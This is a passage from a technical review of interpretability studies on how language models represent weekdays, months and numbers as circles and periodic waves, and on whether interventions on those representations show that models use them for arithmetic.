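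Both groups agree about the hidden state, where Wu and colleagues' own direction flipped about 70% of the answers. This is reassuring for circular probes, since Engels and colleagues also intervened on the hidden state and fitted their plane to the days without optimising its effect on the answer. A probe on the full hidden state with no ridge penalty is riskier. It can put large weights on directions in which the hidden states barely vary, and intervening with the pseudoinverse then pushes the hidden state along those directions, which may be dormant. Fitting the probe to a few principal components reduces this risk. Intervening along A also reduces it, because multiplying by S shrinks the directions with little variation.

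### Controls for an intervention on the circle

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, use most of the controls that a circular intervention needs. They removed the direction in the hidden states that separates images from text while models trained on both worked on text alone. In Chameleon-7B, this lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on a logic task by 5.6.

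**A random plane.** None of 101 random directions matched that difference between the tasks. For a circle, the equivalent test is to move the hidden state by the same distance in many random planes. This control is lenient because a random plane in 4,096 dimensions contains on average only 0.05% of the variance, and the model may not use it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested directions whose removal reduced the hidden state's squared length by as much as removing the real direction did. Over a block of early layers, the average difference between the tasks was −1.9 points for these directions and 15.2 for the real one. Circular probes fitted to shuffled day orders provide an even closer comparison, because their planes also separate the days.

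**Off-target effects.** The logic task showed that the model could still reason. For a weekday circle, one could apply an intervention that moves Monday to Thursday, then ask for the French word for Monday. The answer should become the French word for Thursday if the circle encodes the day in general. One could also check that answers to questions without weekdays stay the same. In two of the models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, probes could decode spatial information from the image-understanding pathway, but removing directions there caused no selective loss on spatial tasks. Some of these removals damaged all the tasks, so accuracy on the target task alone would have been misleading.

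As a further control, the test should include rotations of several sizes. If the model uses the circle, rotating by one, two and three steps should move the answer by one, two and three days, whereas a general disturbance would only cause more errors as it grows. Reporting only the size that works best repeats the problem of selecting the best of many probes. When Zhang and colleagues had to choose an intervention strength, they selected it on 125 examples and measured the effect on another 125. The prompts used to fit the plane should also be different from those used for the intervention.

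Finally, the intervention should cover several layers, because a feature the model uses usually affects the output only within a limited range of layers. The weekday circle, for example, had its effect in the layers before the model copied the day elsewhere.

### What a null result leaves open

If changing the circle doesn't change the answer, the first check is to replace the whole hidden state at the same token and layer. If that doesn't change the answer either, the model has already moved the information elsewhere or never used it at that position, so the experiment hasn't tested whether the model uses the circle.

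If replacing the whole hidden state does work, the model may be reading the day from another part of it, such as a harmonic or a separate direction for each day. Copies can exist in other layers too. In Emu3, another model that Zhang and colleagues studied, removing the direction from early layers harmed nearly the same tasks as removing it from late layers, which suggests redundant copies. Makelov and colleagues mention backup components that become active only when an intervention disturbs the usual ones. Averaging out the rest of the hidden state, as Engels and colleagues did, removes copies at the same position but not those elsewhere.

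The plane may also be slightly wrong, because the probe found directions for reading the value and the intervention needed directions for changing it. Or the shift may have been too small to affect the answer. DAS learns the plane from its effect on the answer, so it can find one that the probe missed, but that plane may work through a dormant pathway. If a model can't do the task, like GPT-2 with weekdays, there is no correct answer to shift, and its circle could still serve some other purpose.

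## Worked case: the digits of numbers

Levy and Geva's study is a good case to evaluate because it starts from a pattern in a model's mistakes, then uses a probe, a comparison with alternatives and an intervention. They conclude that language models represent a number as a set of circles, one for each decimal digit. Later studies found more evidence for the units-digit circle, but also structure that separate digits can't explain.

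### Mistakes that look like misread digits

Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, which was often not the last. If the correct answer is 833, for example, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. A model that added approximate magnitudes would instead make mostly small errors.

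In a second task, the model had to choose the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. It was wrong for 6% of pairs when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If it compared magnitudes, the pairs that differed in the hundreds should have been the easiest.

These errors suggest a code based on digits, but they could also arise after the model has read the inputs correctly. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J on sums of two numbers below 100, over 70% of the wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. Missed carries do not seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low, because the units digits were no more likely to require a carry in those cases than in others. The model's final scores for the candidate answers rose and fell with period 10, so numbers 10 away from the correct one also scored highly.

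### One probe per digit

Levy and Geva gave the models each number from 1 to 2,000 on its own and fitted a separate circular probe for each digit, base and layer. The base-10 probes recovered every digit of 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, while a single circle with 2,000 positions recovered fewer than 1%.

Mistral's result is more informative in one respect. Mistral tokenizes each digit separately, so probes at the last token could recover the earlier digits only if the model had carried information about them forward to that token.

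The probes also worked on number words, which were not in their training data. At the best layer of Llama 3 8B, they correctly decoded 35 of the 51 words from "zero" to "fifty". Choosing the best layer on so few words inflates the score, but it is too far above chance to be luck.

### Is the comparison between bases fair?

Scoring whole numbers puts small bases at a disadvantage, so the last column of the table converts Llama's score to accuracy per digit, again assuming independent errors.

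| Base | Digits needed for 2,000 | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama, per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 16% | 13% | 85% |
| 3 | 7 | 6% | 2% | 67% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% | 72% | 92% |
| 7 | 4 | 8% | 5% | 53% |
| 9 | 4 | 7% | 8% | 51% |
| 10 | 4 | 91% | 92% | 98% |
| 14 | 3 | 6% | 5% | 39% |

The advantage of base 10 is real. Bases 7 to 9 also need at most four digits, but they score between 5% and 8%, and base 14 does no better with only three digits. The comparison with base 2 is unfair, because the probes read most of its digits correctly despite a score of 16%.

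Base 5 scores surprisingly high, which Levy and Geva note but don't explain. A number's last base-5 digit is its remainder after division by 5, which its last decimal digit determines. The base-5 digit before that depends on both the decimal tens digit t and the units digit u. It is 2t modulo 5 if u is less than 5, and 2t + 1 modulo 5 otherwise.

If the hidden state were just the sum of one vector for t and another for u, a circular probe could find the position for 2t but couldn't add the extra step, because the direction of that step on the circle depends on t. Its best output would lie midway between two labels, and it would read this digit correctly only about half the time. But the probes recovered all the base-5 digits of 67% and 72% of the numbers, so the hidden states must contain something besides separate decimal digits. One candidate is a wave of period 25, which depends on the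 last two digits together and would be enough to read the second base-5 digit.

### Flipping a digit by five

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the circles by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and editing the number's hidden state at layer 3. Adding 5 to a digit moves it half a turn around its circle, so they reversed the hidden state's components along the probe's two directions. Doing this for the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325. They tried this with each digit of every number from 0 to 999.

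| Digit flipped | Exactly the intended number | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 15% | 50% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |

An answer counts as close if it misses the intended number by at most about one step of the edited digit. For comparison, they tried an edit based on *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2025), which describes a number's value as a position along a line. They adapted this edit to aim at a particular number, and it gave the exact result in under 1% of cases. Replacing the number with a random one would succeed 0.1% of the time.

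Both baselines are easy to beat. If the edit had only scrambled the chosen digit, so that the model picked one of the nine other digits at random and left the rest of the number alone, the answer would be exactly right 11% of the time, about as often as in the experiment. It would be close about 33% of the time, well below the observed 47% to 50%. The near misses are therefore the evidence that the order of the digits matters. They are most convincing for the units digit, because a random number would be within 100 of the target in about a fifth of cases but within 1 in only 0.3%.

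Near misses could be so common because the edit leaves a parity signal unchanged. When a digit changes by 5, the waves of period 10, 3⅓ and 2 have to reverse, while those of period 5 and 2.5 stay the same. The edit targets only the period-10 wave, so the period-2 wave still has the old parity. If the edit is meant to change a 5 to a 0, the edited circle points to 0 but the parity signal still indicates an odd digit, and the nearest odd digits are 9 and 1. Reversing the parity direction as well would test this explanation.

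The size of the edit is another reason for caution. Levy and Geva made the reversed components 19 times as long as the originals, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They reasoned that a stronger signal would outweigh any other representations of the number. But such a large edit puts the hidden state far outside its normal range. The need for it may also mean that the probe's weights don't closely match the directions in which the model writes the digit.

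The prompt "375 + 0 =" also limits the experiment, because a model can answer it by copying the first number. The experiment therefore tests whether the circles affect copying, not whether the model uses them to add. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on arithmetic. It used interventions to identify separate groups of MLP neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, both in models that tokenize numbers digit by digit and in models that tokenize them whole.

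### Recovering the exact number

A single circle with 2,000 positions failed to recover the exact value, but Kadlčík and colleagues recovered it for nearly every held-out number by combining many waves, as described earlier. They also tried a straight line, a logarithmic scale and binary digits, and the waves did best in all but one model. Štefánik and colleagues later fitted such probes to every layer of six models, using numbers in ordinary sentences. Most accuracies below 80% came from the first and last layers.

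Kadlčík and colleagues then asked whether the numbers their probe misread also caused mistakes in arithmetic. The share of addition errors that involved a misread number ranged from 1% in Llama 3 3B to 41% in OLMo 2 13B.

These shares are hard to interpret unless we know how often such numbers occur. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The addition test used pairs of numbers from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only misread number that could be one of the two being added. It appears in 0.4% of the problems but in 4.6% of those the model got wrong, which is about eleven times as high. Comparing 4 with other one-digit numbers would be fairer, since the model may make more errors on all of them.

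They also adjusted the embeddings of the four misread tokens until the probe read them correctly, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%. This suggests that the model uses the wave pattern, or something closely related to it. But four tokens are a small sample, and they did not compare this adjustment with other ways of making an unusual embedding more typical.

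### A correct digit behind a wrong answer

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* examines cases where Gemma 2 2B gives the wrong answer. The dataset contains 800 sums of two three-digit numbers, and the model got the hundreds digit wrong in half of them. In the last layers, probes read the correct hundreds digit with over 90% accuracy. Even if the probes were correct on every sum the model got right, they must have been correct on at least 80% of the sums it got wrong.

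One set of probes read the correct digit from the model's activations, and another read the digit the model was about to give. When the two disagreed, the model had probably made a mistake. Most error detectors based on this comparison were over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors fitted to plain sums were about 85% accurate on the steps of worked solutions to word problems, without further training.

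The practical benefit was small. The best detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, of which 178 were errors and 22 were correct. When asked to redo the flagged steps, the model corrected at most 21 of the errors. With most versions of the request, it left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

One objection is that the probes might do the addition themselves. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) includes a test of this for linear probes, which include circular ones. In a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, linear probes read the last digits of the two numbers with 87.0% and 98.1% accuracy, but the last digit of their sum with only 12.7%, barely above chance. The linear probes evidently could not add the two digits, even though they could usually read each one.

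A different kind of fine-tuning raised the accuracy for the sum's last digit to 84.8%. In the same model, the parity probe reached 100% and the probe for the remainder modulo 5 reached 95.8%. Combining those two probes' predictions would give the last digit with 95.8% accuracy, so the period-10 probe missed some of the information.

### Remainders in eight pretrained models

Fu and colleagues fitted residue classifiers to the number embeddings of eight pretrained models. For remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, Cohen's kappa was at least 98 out of 100 in every model. The models differ much more at other moduli:

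| Model | Parameters | mod 3 | mod 4 | mod 7 | mod 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | −3.5 | 64.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | −10.4 | 77.6 | −12.8 | −8.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3B | 34.3 | 95.7 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8B | 99.4 | 96.8 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2B | 73.7 | 98.8 | −10.1 | −1.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7B | 48.5 | 84.0 | −8.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 99.8 | 82.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
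| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 98.8 | 98.4 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

These scores help explain the failures in Levy and Geva's comparison. In base 7, the last digit is the remainder modulo 7, and a linear probe can't read it from Llama-3-8B's embeddings. In base 3, the last digit is readable, but the last two digits together give the remainder modulo 9, which is barely readable.

The scores for modulo 3 are further evidence of structure beyond decimal digits. A number's remainder modulo 3 depends on the sum of all its digits, so a linear probe couldn't compute it from digits stored separately. Llama-3-8B's embeddings must therefore contain a pattern with period 3.

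DeepSeek-V3's kappa of 84.4 for modulo 7 corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%. DeepSeek-V3 is by far the largest model in the table, but it also differs from the others in its training data and architecture, so we can't tell from this one model which difference explains the result. Size isn't the only factor for modulo 3, since Mamba-2.8B does much better than Falcon-Mamba-7B.

The result for modulo 7 also shows that accuracy depends heavily on the kind of probe. Kadlčík and colleagues could recover the exact number from the Llama 3 embeddings, and the number determines its remainder modulo 7. But their probe first scores all thousand numbers and picks the highest-scoring one, a step that a linear classifier with seven outputs can't reproduce.

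#### Numbers with several tokens

Fu and colleagues extended the test to numbers up to 999,999, using the middle-layer hidden state at the last token. For Llama-3-8B, kappa was at least 98.5 for remainders modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100, and 92.1 for modulo 1,000. They describe this as a harder test because the number can't be identified from the last token alone, so the model has to carry information between tokens.

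For most six-digit numbers in Llama 3, however, the last token is enough to determine all of these remainders. The tokeniser splits 123456 into 123 and 456, and 456 is already the remainder modulo 1,000. Six-digit numbers make up 90% of numbers below a million. There are also only about a thousand possible last tokens, so a probe can memorise a position for each unless the train/test split keeps all numbers with the same last token on one side.

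Of the remainders with published scores, only the one modulo 7 requires both tokens. Since 1,000 is one less than a multiple of 7, 123456 has the same remainder as 456 − 123 = 333, namely 4. Kappa for modulo 7 was between −1.8 and 2.7 in all seven models tested. A linear probe can't read remainders modulo 7 from these models' single-token numbers either, so the scores don't show that the models fail to combine tokens.

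GPT-2 provides better evidence that information moves between tokens. It has no token for 181 of the numbers below 1,000, so the last three digits don't form a token in at least roughly a fifth of six-digit numbers. Its kappa of 98.1 for modulo 1,000 would hardly be possible without digits from earlier tokens. Fu and colleagues also report success with modulo 10,000, which requires a digit from the preceding token in Llama 3 too.

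### Testing the periods with a helix

A probe can show that a period is decodable, but Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether waves with the chosen periods are enough for the model to add. They fitted the hidden states in the opposite direction to a probe, predicting the vector from the number:

h(a) = C · (a, cos 2πa/T₁, sin 2πa/T₁, cos 2πa/T₂, sin 2πa/T₂, …),

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The steady term a and the waves together trace a generalised helix. The columns of C are the directions in which the hidden state changes with each term, so this fit yields writing directions.

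To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and replaced that number's hidden state with the fitted vector for a. They then measured how much the score of the correct answer to a + b rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer, along with results for three other tasks.

| Replacement vector | a + b | a − 23 | a × 1.5 | Solve x − a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real hidden state for a | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 | 6.70 |
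| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| Waves without the steady term | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.85 | 4.34 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 | 4.77 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the real hidden state, more than the first nine principal components do. The polynomial does much worse, so not just any smooth curve works. For multiplication by 1.5 and for the equation, the principal components do better than the helix, which suggests that the model also uses structure that the helix leaves out.

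The study includes several of the controls that the weekday interventions lacked. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no relevant effect. The helix fitted to them in the correct order still did better than the principal components on numbers left out of the fit. Removing that helix's directions from the hidden state harmed addition about as much as removing the whole hidden state.

The Fourier spectrum left it unclear whether the model uses a wave of period 2, because the peak at that period was visible with 360 numbers but disappeared with 361. Including the period-2 wave in the patching experiments improved the result, so the model appears to use it.

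The evidence for a period of exactly 100 is weaker. The test numbers are only 0 to 99, so this wave completes only one cycle, and a slightly longer period would fit almost as well. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they chose 100 partly because our number system is base 10.

#### Is the tens digit really a digit?

Levy and Geva's circular probe could decode the tens digit from the period-100 wave, which follows the size of the number, even if the embeddings contain no separate circle for that digit. A smooth wave with this period turns by 3.6° with each number, so 39 and 40 are neighbours. A circular probe can centre each block of ten numbers on the position of its tens digit. The numbers ending in 0 and 9 are then 16.2° from that position, just within the tolerance of 18°.

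With only this wave, a probe could reach 98% accuracy per digit only if the angle were accurate to about 1.5°, so Levy and Geva's probes probably use something else as well. Sorting the tens probe's errors by the number's last digit would help test this. The errors should be concentrated on numbers ending in 0 and 9 if the probe relies mainly on the slow wave, and spread evenly if the model has a separate position for each tens digit.

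## Worked case: weekday and month circles that the addition does not use

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B mostly does month arithmetic by adding ordinary numbers and converting the sum to a month, even though it has a circle of twelve months. To find the month six months after August, for example, it would add 6 to 8, get 14, and convert 14 to February. It does the addition in base 10, on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Going halfway round the month circle from August would give the same answer.

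### Calendar questions and wrap-around errors

The study covers months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. It combines every starting point with every offset from one step to two full cycles. A prompt needs wrapping if the sum exceeds the length of the cycle, as in four months after October, where 10 + 4 = 14.

| Task | Prompts | Offsets up to one cycle | All offsets | No wrapping | Wrapping |
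|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 81.9% | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 91.8% | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 97.0% | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |

A circle has no beginning or end, so a model that rotated along it should add four months to October as accurately as to January. The gap between the last two columns suggests that January has a special status as the first month, though the gap is partly due to longer offsets, which wrap more often and are harder anyway. With offsets of at most twelve months, the model answered all 66 non-wrapping prompts and 52 of the 78 wrapping ones correctly. The corresponding figures for weekdays differ little, at 20 of 21 and 25 of 28.

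These errors also depend on the wording. Accuracy fell to 51% and 19% on two other versions of the month question. The slightly older Llama 3 8B correctly answered nearly all the month questions from Engels and colleagues, including those that wrap past the end of the year. The errors are therefore only weak evidence about the method, and the main evidence comes from interventions.

### How distributed alignment search works

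Replacing a whole hidden state changes everything the model represents at that position. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a few directions that carry a single quantity, so that a researcher can change that quantity without changing the rest. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

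They use a network with two neurons to explain why the search should cover directions and not just neurons. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. For the input (0, 1), the neurons have the values −0.34 and 0.94. If the first neuron carried x₁, copying its value from a run on (1, 1), which is 0.60, should change the answer to "true". But the sum is then only 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The network has rotated its inputs by 20 degrees, which spreads x₁ over both neurons. After rotating the hidden vector back, the first coordinate is exactly x₁, and copying that coordinate gives the right answer.

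In a large model, nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. Choose a quantity that the model might compute, such as the named month.
2. Take pairs of prompts, one to run and one to copy from, and work out the correct answer if only that quantity changed.
3. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of directions k. The directions are the columns of a matrix R, which are perpendicular and have length 1.
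4. Run the first prompt, but replace its hidden state h by h + RRᵀ(h′ − h), where h′ is the hidden state from the second prompt.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the expected answer more probable, without changing the model's weights.
6. On new pairs, count how often the model gives the expected answer. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

For example, suppose the model runs "one month after July" and we copy from "three months after January". Copying the named month should give February, copying the offset should give October, and copying the answer should give April.

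Because DAS optimises the effect of the intervention, it can succeed even where there is nothing meaningful to find. Geiger and colleagues tried it on random networks that had 16-dimensional inputs and performed at chance. The search achieved nothing in small networks, but interchange accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because there were many more random mechanisms to select from. Llama's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so a high score at one layer needs further support.

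Researchers can also mislabel what a successful search finds. In a fine-tuned BERT model, DAS perfectly isolated directions that seemed to represent the relation between two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal". But a second search split those directions almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the model had stored the two words there rather than their relation.

### The computation at layer 18

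Feucht and colleagues ran DAS at the last token of the prompt, before and after the MLP in every layer. They used up to 8 directions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and plain addition. The table gives the interchange accuracies before and after the MLP in layer 18.

| Task | Starting point, before | Offset, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
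| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The offset arrives at the last token around layer 15, and the starting point follows by layer 18. Immediately after the layer-18 MLP, the score for the named month drops by about 80 points, and interventions can change the answer directly. This MLP therefore appears to combine the two inputs. In plain addition, DAS can't separate the two numbers cleanly even before the MLP, perhaps because the model has already begun to combine them.

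The test pairs were new but came from the same pool of prompts as the training pairs, so the scores don't show that the directions work for unfamiliar prompts. The comparison between layers is more convincing because DAS was equally flexible in every layer, yet the change from inputs to answer occurred at the same place in all three calendar tasks.

### A circle that appears too late

The study also fitted circular probes to the top five principal components and found the circle across the layers at the weekday or month token. At the last token, probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer had begun to emerge at layer 18. If the model computed the answer by rotating the calendar circle, the answer should have been on that circle as soon as the model combined the inputs.

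The missing circle is weak evidence on its own, because a circle can exist in the model without showing up in five components. In Mistral 7B, for instance, the circle for the answer became visible only after Engels and colleagues subtracted the effects of the two inputs. Applying the same subtraction to layers 18 to 21 of Llama-3.1-8B would be a fairer test.

### Moving sums between tasks

Patching between calendar questions and ordinary sums directly tests whether the model has computed a number. Feucht and colleagues combined the answer directions that DAS found separately for two tasks, then copied the hidden state along those directions from one task to the other.

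Copying from "6+8=" into any month question should make the model answer February. At layer 18, such interventions succeeded at least 40% of the time in all three calendar tasks, and for months about as often as the model normally answers correctly. The model converted the sum to a month or weekday and did not simply output "14". (For hours, the answers are themselves numbers, so this distinction is less clear.)

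In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum should give 14. The model output the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and the intervention never made a month more probable. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have March as the answer but gave different numbers after patching, and a position on a twelve-month circle could not distinguish them.

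The model answered "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but patching revealed the correct sum, 30. Across all the month questions that the model got wrong, 63% of the interventions gave the correct sum. Many of the errors therefore seem to arise when the model converts the sum to a month, not when it adds.

This is the best evidence in the study for base-10 addition, because DAS did not train any of the directions on patches between tasks. The directions could hold the two inputs instead of their sum, as in the BERT example, but the sharp drop in the named month's score after the MLP makes that less likely.

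#### Answers that are 100 too high

After a patch from months into addition, the model sometimes ranks 114 above 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds digit in calendar questions, where sums are small. The periods may also contribute. The six they single out, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The model must distinguish the two numbers by something else, such as a direction for approximate size, and the patch may not carry enough of it.

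#### The numbering of weekdays

The numbering is less consistent for weekdays. If Monday is 1, patching weekdays into addition gives numbers that are consistently 4 too high, so the researchers count Monday as 5 in these experiments. Counting Saturday as 0 gave the most consistent results for steering with Fourier probes. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

The two numberings may be the same. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and the steering for weekdays used only periods 2, 5 and 10, for which 10 and 0 are equivalent. That would remove the apparent conflict but not explain why Monday should be 5.

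### Steering months with addition probes

The answer directions don't show in what form the model stores the sum, so the study tested this with Fourier probes trained only on plain addition. At layer 18, the probes' outputs also formed circles for months, weekdays and hours, with periods of 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12, 7 or 24.

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the study by Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, illustrates this with 6 + 8. On the circle of period 2, 6 and 8 are both at 0, so their sum is 0. On the circle of period 5, they are at 1 and 3, so their sum is 4. On the circle of period 10, their sum wraps around to 4. Larger periods distinguish 14 from other numbers that end in 4.

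To steer the model from a sum n to another sum n′, Feucht and colleagues first computed the probe's sine and cosine outputs and their radius r at each chosen period T. They then changed the hidden state along the probe's weights to bring the outputs to

(αr sin 2πn′/T, αr cos 2πn′/T),

where α sets the strength of the intervention. "Four months after March" has the sum 7, so setting the circles to 6 should change July to June. Weekdays used periods 2, 5 and 10. Months and hours also used 20 and 50, and only addition used 100.

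Averaged over all prompts, the intervention shifted probability to the intended answer for months, weekdays and hours. The probes were not trained on calendar questions, so this is good evidence that the tasks share a code for numbers. But the intervention needed α = 10, which makes the circles ten times their natural size. Results also varied a lot between prompts. Steering "seven months after January" worked for most targets, while steering "three months after January" largely failed.

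The study concludes that these circles at layer 18 do not fully override later computation, and Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". Part of the problem may be that the intervention uses the probe's reading directions. Repeating the test with writing directions would show whether a smaller change is enough.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Each MLP neuron adds a fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state. For each neuron in layer 18, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of this vector lay within the answer directions for addition. Using a threshold chosen by eye, they found that 28 neurons qualified, about 0.2% of the layer. All the neurons that qualified for the calendar tasks were among these 28, except one for hours.

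The table shows accuracy after setting neurons to zero, for calendar offsets of up to one cycle. The intact model's accuracies differ slightly from those in the main evaluation.

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons off | All others in layer 18 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |

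Turning off 28 neurons does far more damage than turning off the other 99.8% of the layer, so the effect is specific to those neurons. With the 28 off, accuracy is still well above chance, which is 8% for months and 14% for weekdays, so other parts of the model can evidently produce many of the answers without them.

The neurons fall into groups by period. Each group writes to the plane of its own period, and the contributions add up to a vector that points roughly to the sum. For "four hours after 18:00", the groups for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 each point to the position of 22 on their own circle.

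A neuron's activation in this model is the product of two factors, which suits the task because adding angles requires products. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor depends mainly on the starting point and the other mainly on the offset, at least for hours. For example, one factor of a period-5 neuron responds when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the offset is one more than a multiple of 5.

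The short periods make the answer more precise, because they separate neighbouring numbers that almost coincide on the circle of period 100. In the study, turning off just the two parity neurons moved probability from the correct month to the months next to it.

### How the calendar circle can still affect the answer

Engels and colleagues changed the position on the weekday circle, and the answer changed to match. Base-10 addition also predicts this result. If the position on the circle identifies the day, moving it from Monday to Thursday changes the number that goes into the addition, and therefore the sum. Under this account, the circle encodes the day, and no later layer has to rotate it.

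The order of the layers fits too. The interventions on the day or month token lost their effect around layers 15 to 17, just before the addition at layer 18. In Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues located the answer to month questions at the last token around layers 20 to 25, which fits a conversion from number to month after the addition. Such a conversion could also have produced the ring for the answer in Mistral.

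This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has traced the whole path. The two studies used different models, and neither shows how a model turns the month token's circle into a number. Feucht and colleagues also do not establish how the model converts the sum back into a month. One could test the first step in Llama-3.1-8B by moving "August" to October's position on the circle in "six months after August", then patching the layer-18 answer directions into an ordinary sum. If the model gets the number from the circle, the result should be 16 instead of 14.

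The evidence that this model adds in base 10 is strong for months and hours and somewhat weaker for weekdays, because of their unusual numbering. It is harder to establish that the model never rotates the calendar circle. The patches between tasks often failed, and the model kept some accuracy without the 28 neurons, so it could also be using a second method. The study also did not test questions that count backwards or ask for the distance between two months.

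### Why a model has the circle at all

A model can acquire a month circle just by learning which words tend to occur together. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive this for simple word embeddings such as word2vec.

Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. These methods choose vectors whose inner products approximate

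M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

which is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance would predict. Now suppose that, for months, this quantity depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same value as June and July. We can then write M_ij = C(i − j), counting round the year. Each row of the 12 × 12 matrix M is the row above it shifted by one place. Multiplying such a matrix by a wave gives back the same wave, only scaled:

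Σ_j C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λ_k cos(2πki/12), with λ_k = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πkd/12).

The sum for λ_k runs over d = 0 to 11, and the same holds for the sine, with the same λ_k. The waves are therefore the eigenvectors of M. If no λ_k is negative, vectors with these inner products have, for each k from 1 to 5, the two coordinates

√(λ_k/6) cos(2πki/12) and √(λ_k/6) sin(2πki/12),

apart from a rotation of the whole space. There is also a constant coordinate and one that alternates between odd and even months.

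For k = 1, the two coordinates form a circle with the months in order. If C falls steadily as the interval grows, λ₁ is larger than the values for the other harmonics, so PCA finds this circle first. Suppose C shrinks to 37% of its value with every three months of separation, counted the shorter way round the year. The circle then accounts for 60% of the variance among the months, and the k = 2 wave for 16%. With twelve unrelated vectors of equal length, the circle and the k = 2 wave would each account for 18%.

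Karkada and colleagues found the predicted pattern in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. For the Wikipedia embeddings, they left May out when computing the principal components because "may" is also a common verb. The proof covers only word embeddings, so the match with Gemma is empirical.

The circle doesn't depend on months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues erased the month–month entries from M and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and their co-occurrence with month names contains the same information. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words were not. In their model, the eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words. The erased block stays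 at 12 × 12 entries, so erasing it makes little difference.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation, based on compression, in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained a network to compress a list of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage into far fewer numbers, then reconstruct the list. The months formed a circle in the network's weights, as they did when the researchers applied PCA directly to the data for the months. When space is limited, giving correlated words overlapping vectors is efficient because the network can then use "December" to help reconstruct "Christmas". When the network had more space, the month vectors became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

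Prieto and colleagues distinguish such circles from those that a network develops to do calculations. In their modular-addition network, each pair of numbers occurred only once, so co-occurrence could not have produced the circle that formed. The network got 94% of sums right when they kept only its sine and cosine directions, and 3% when they removed those directions.

Llama's calendar circle could well come from word co-occurrence in the training text. That would also explain why GPT-2 has clear weekday and month circles although it can't answer the calendar questions. But a model can also learn during training to compute with such a circle, so the circle's origin doesn't determine whether the model uses it.

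## Whether points between the weekdays mean anything

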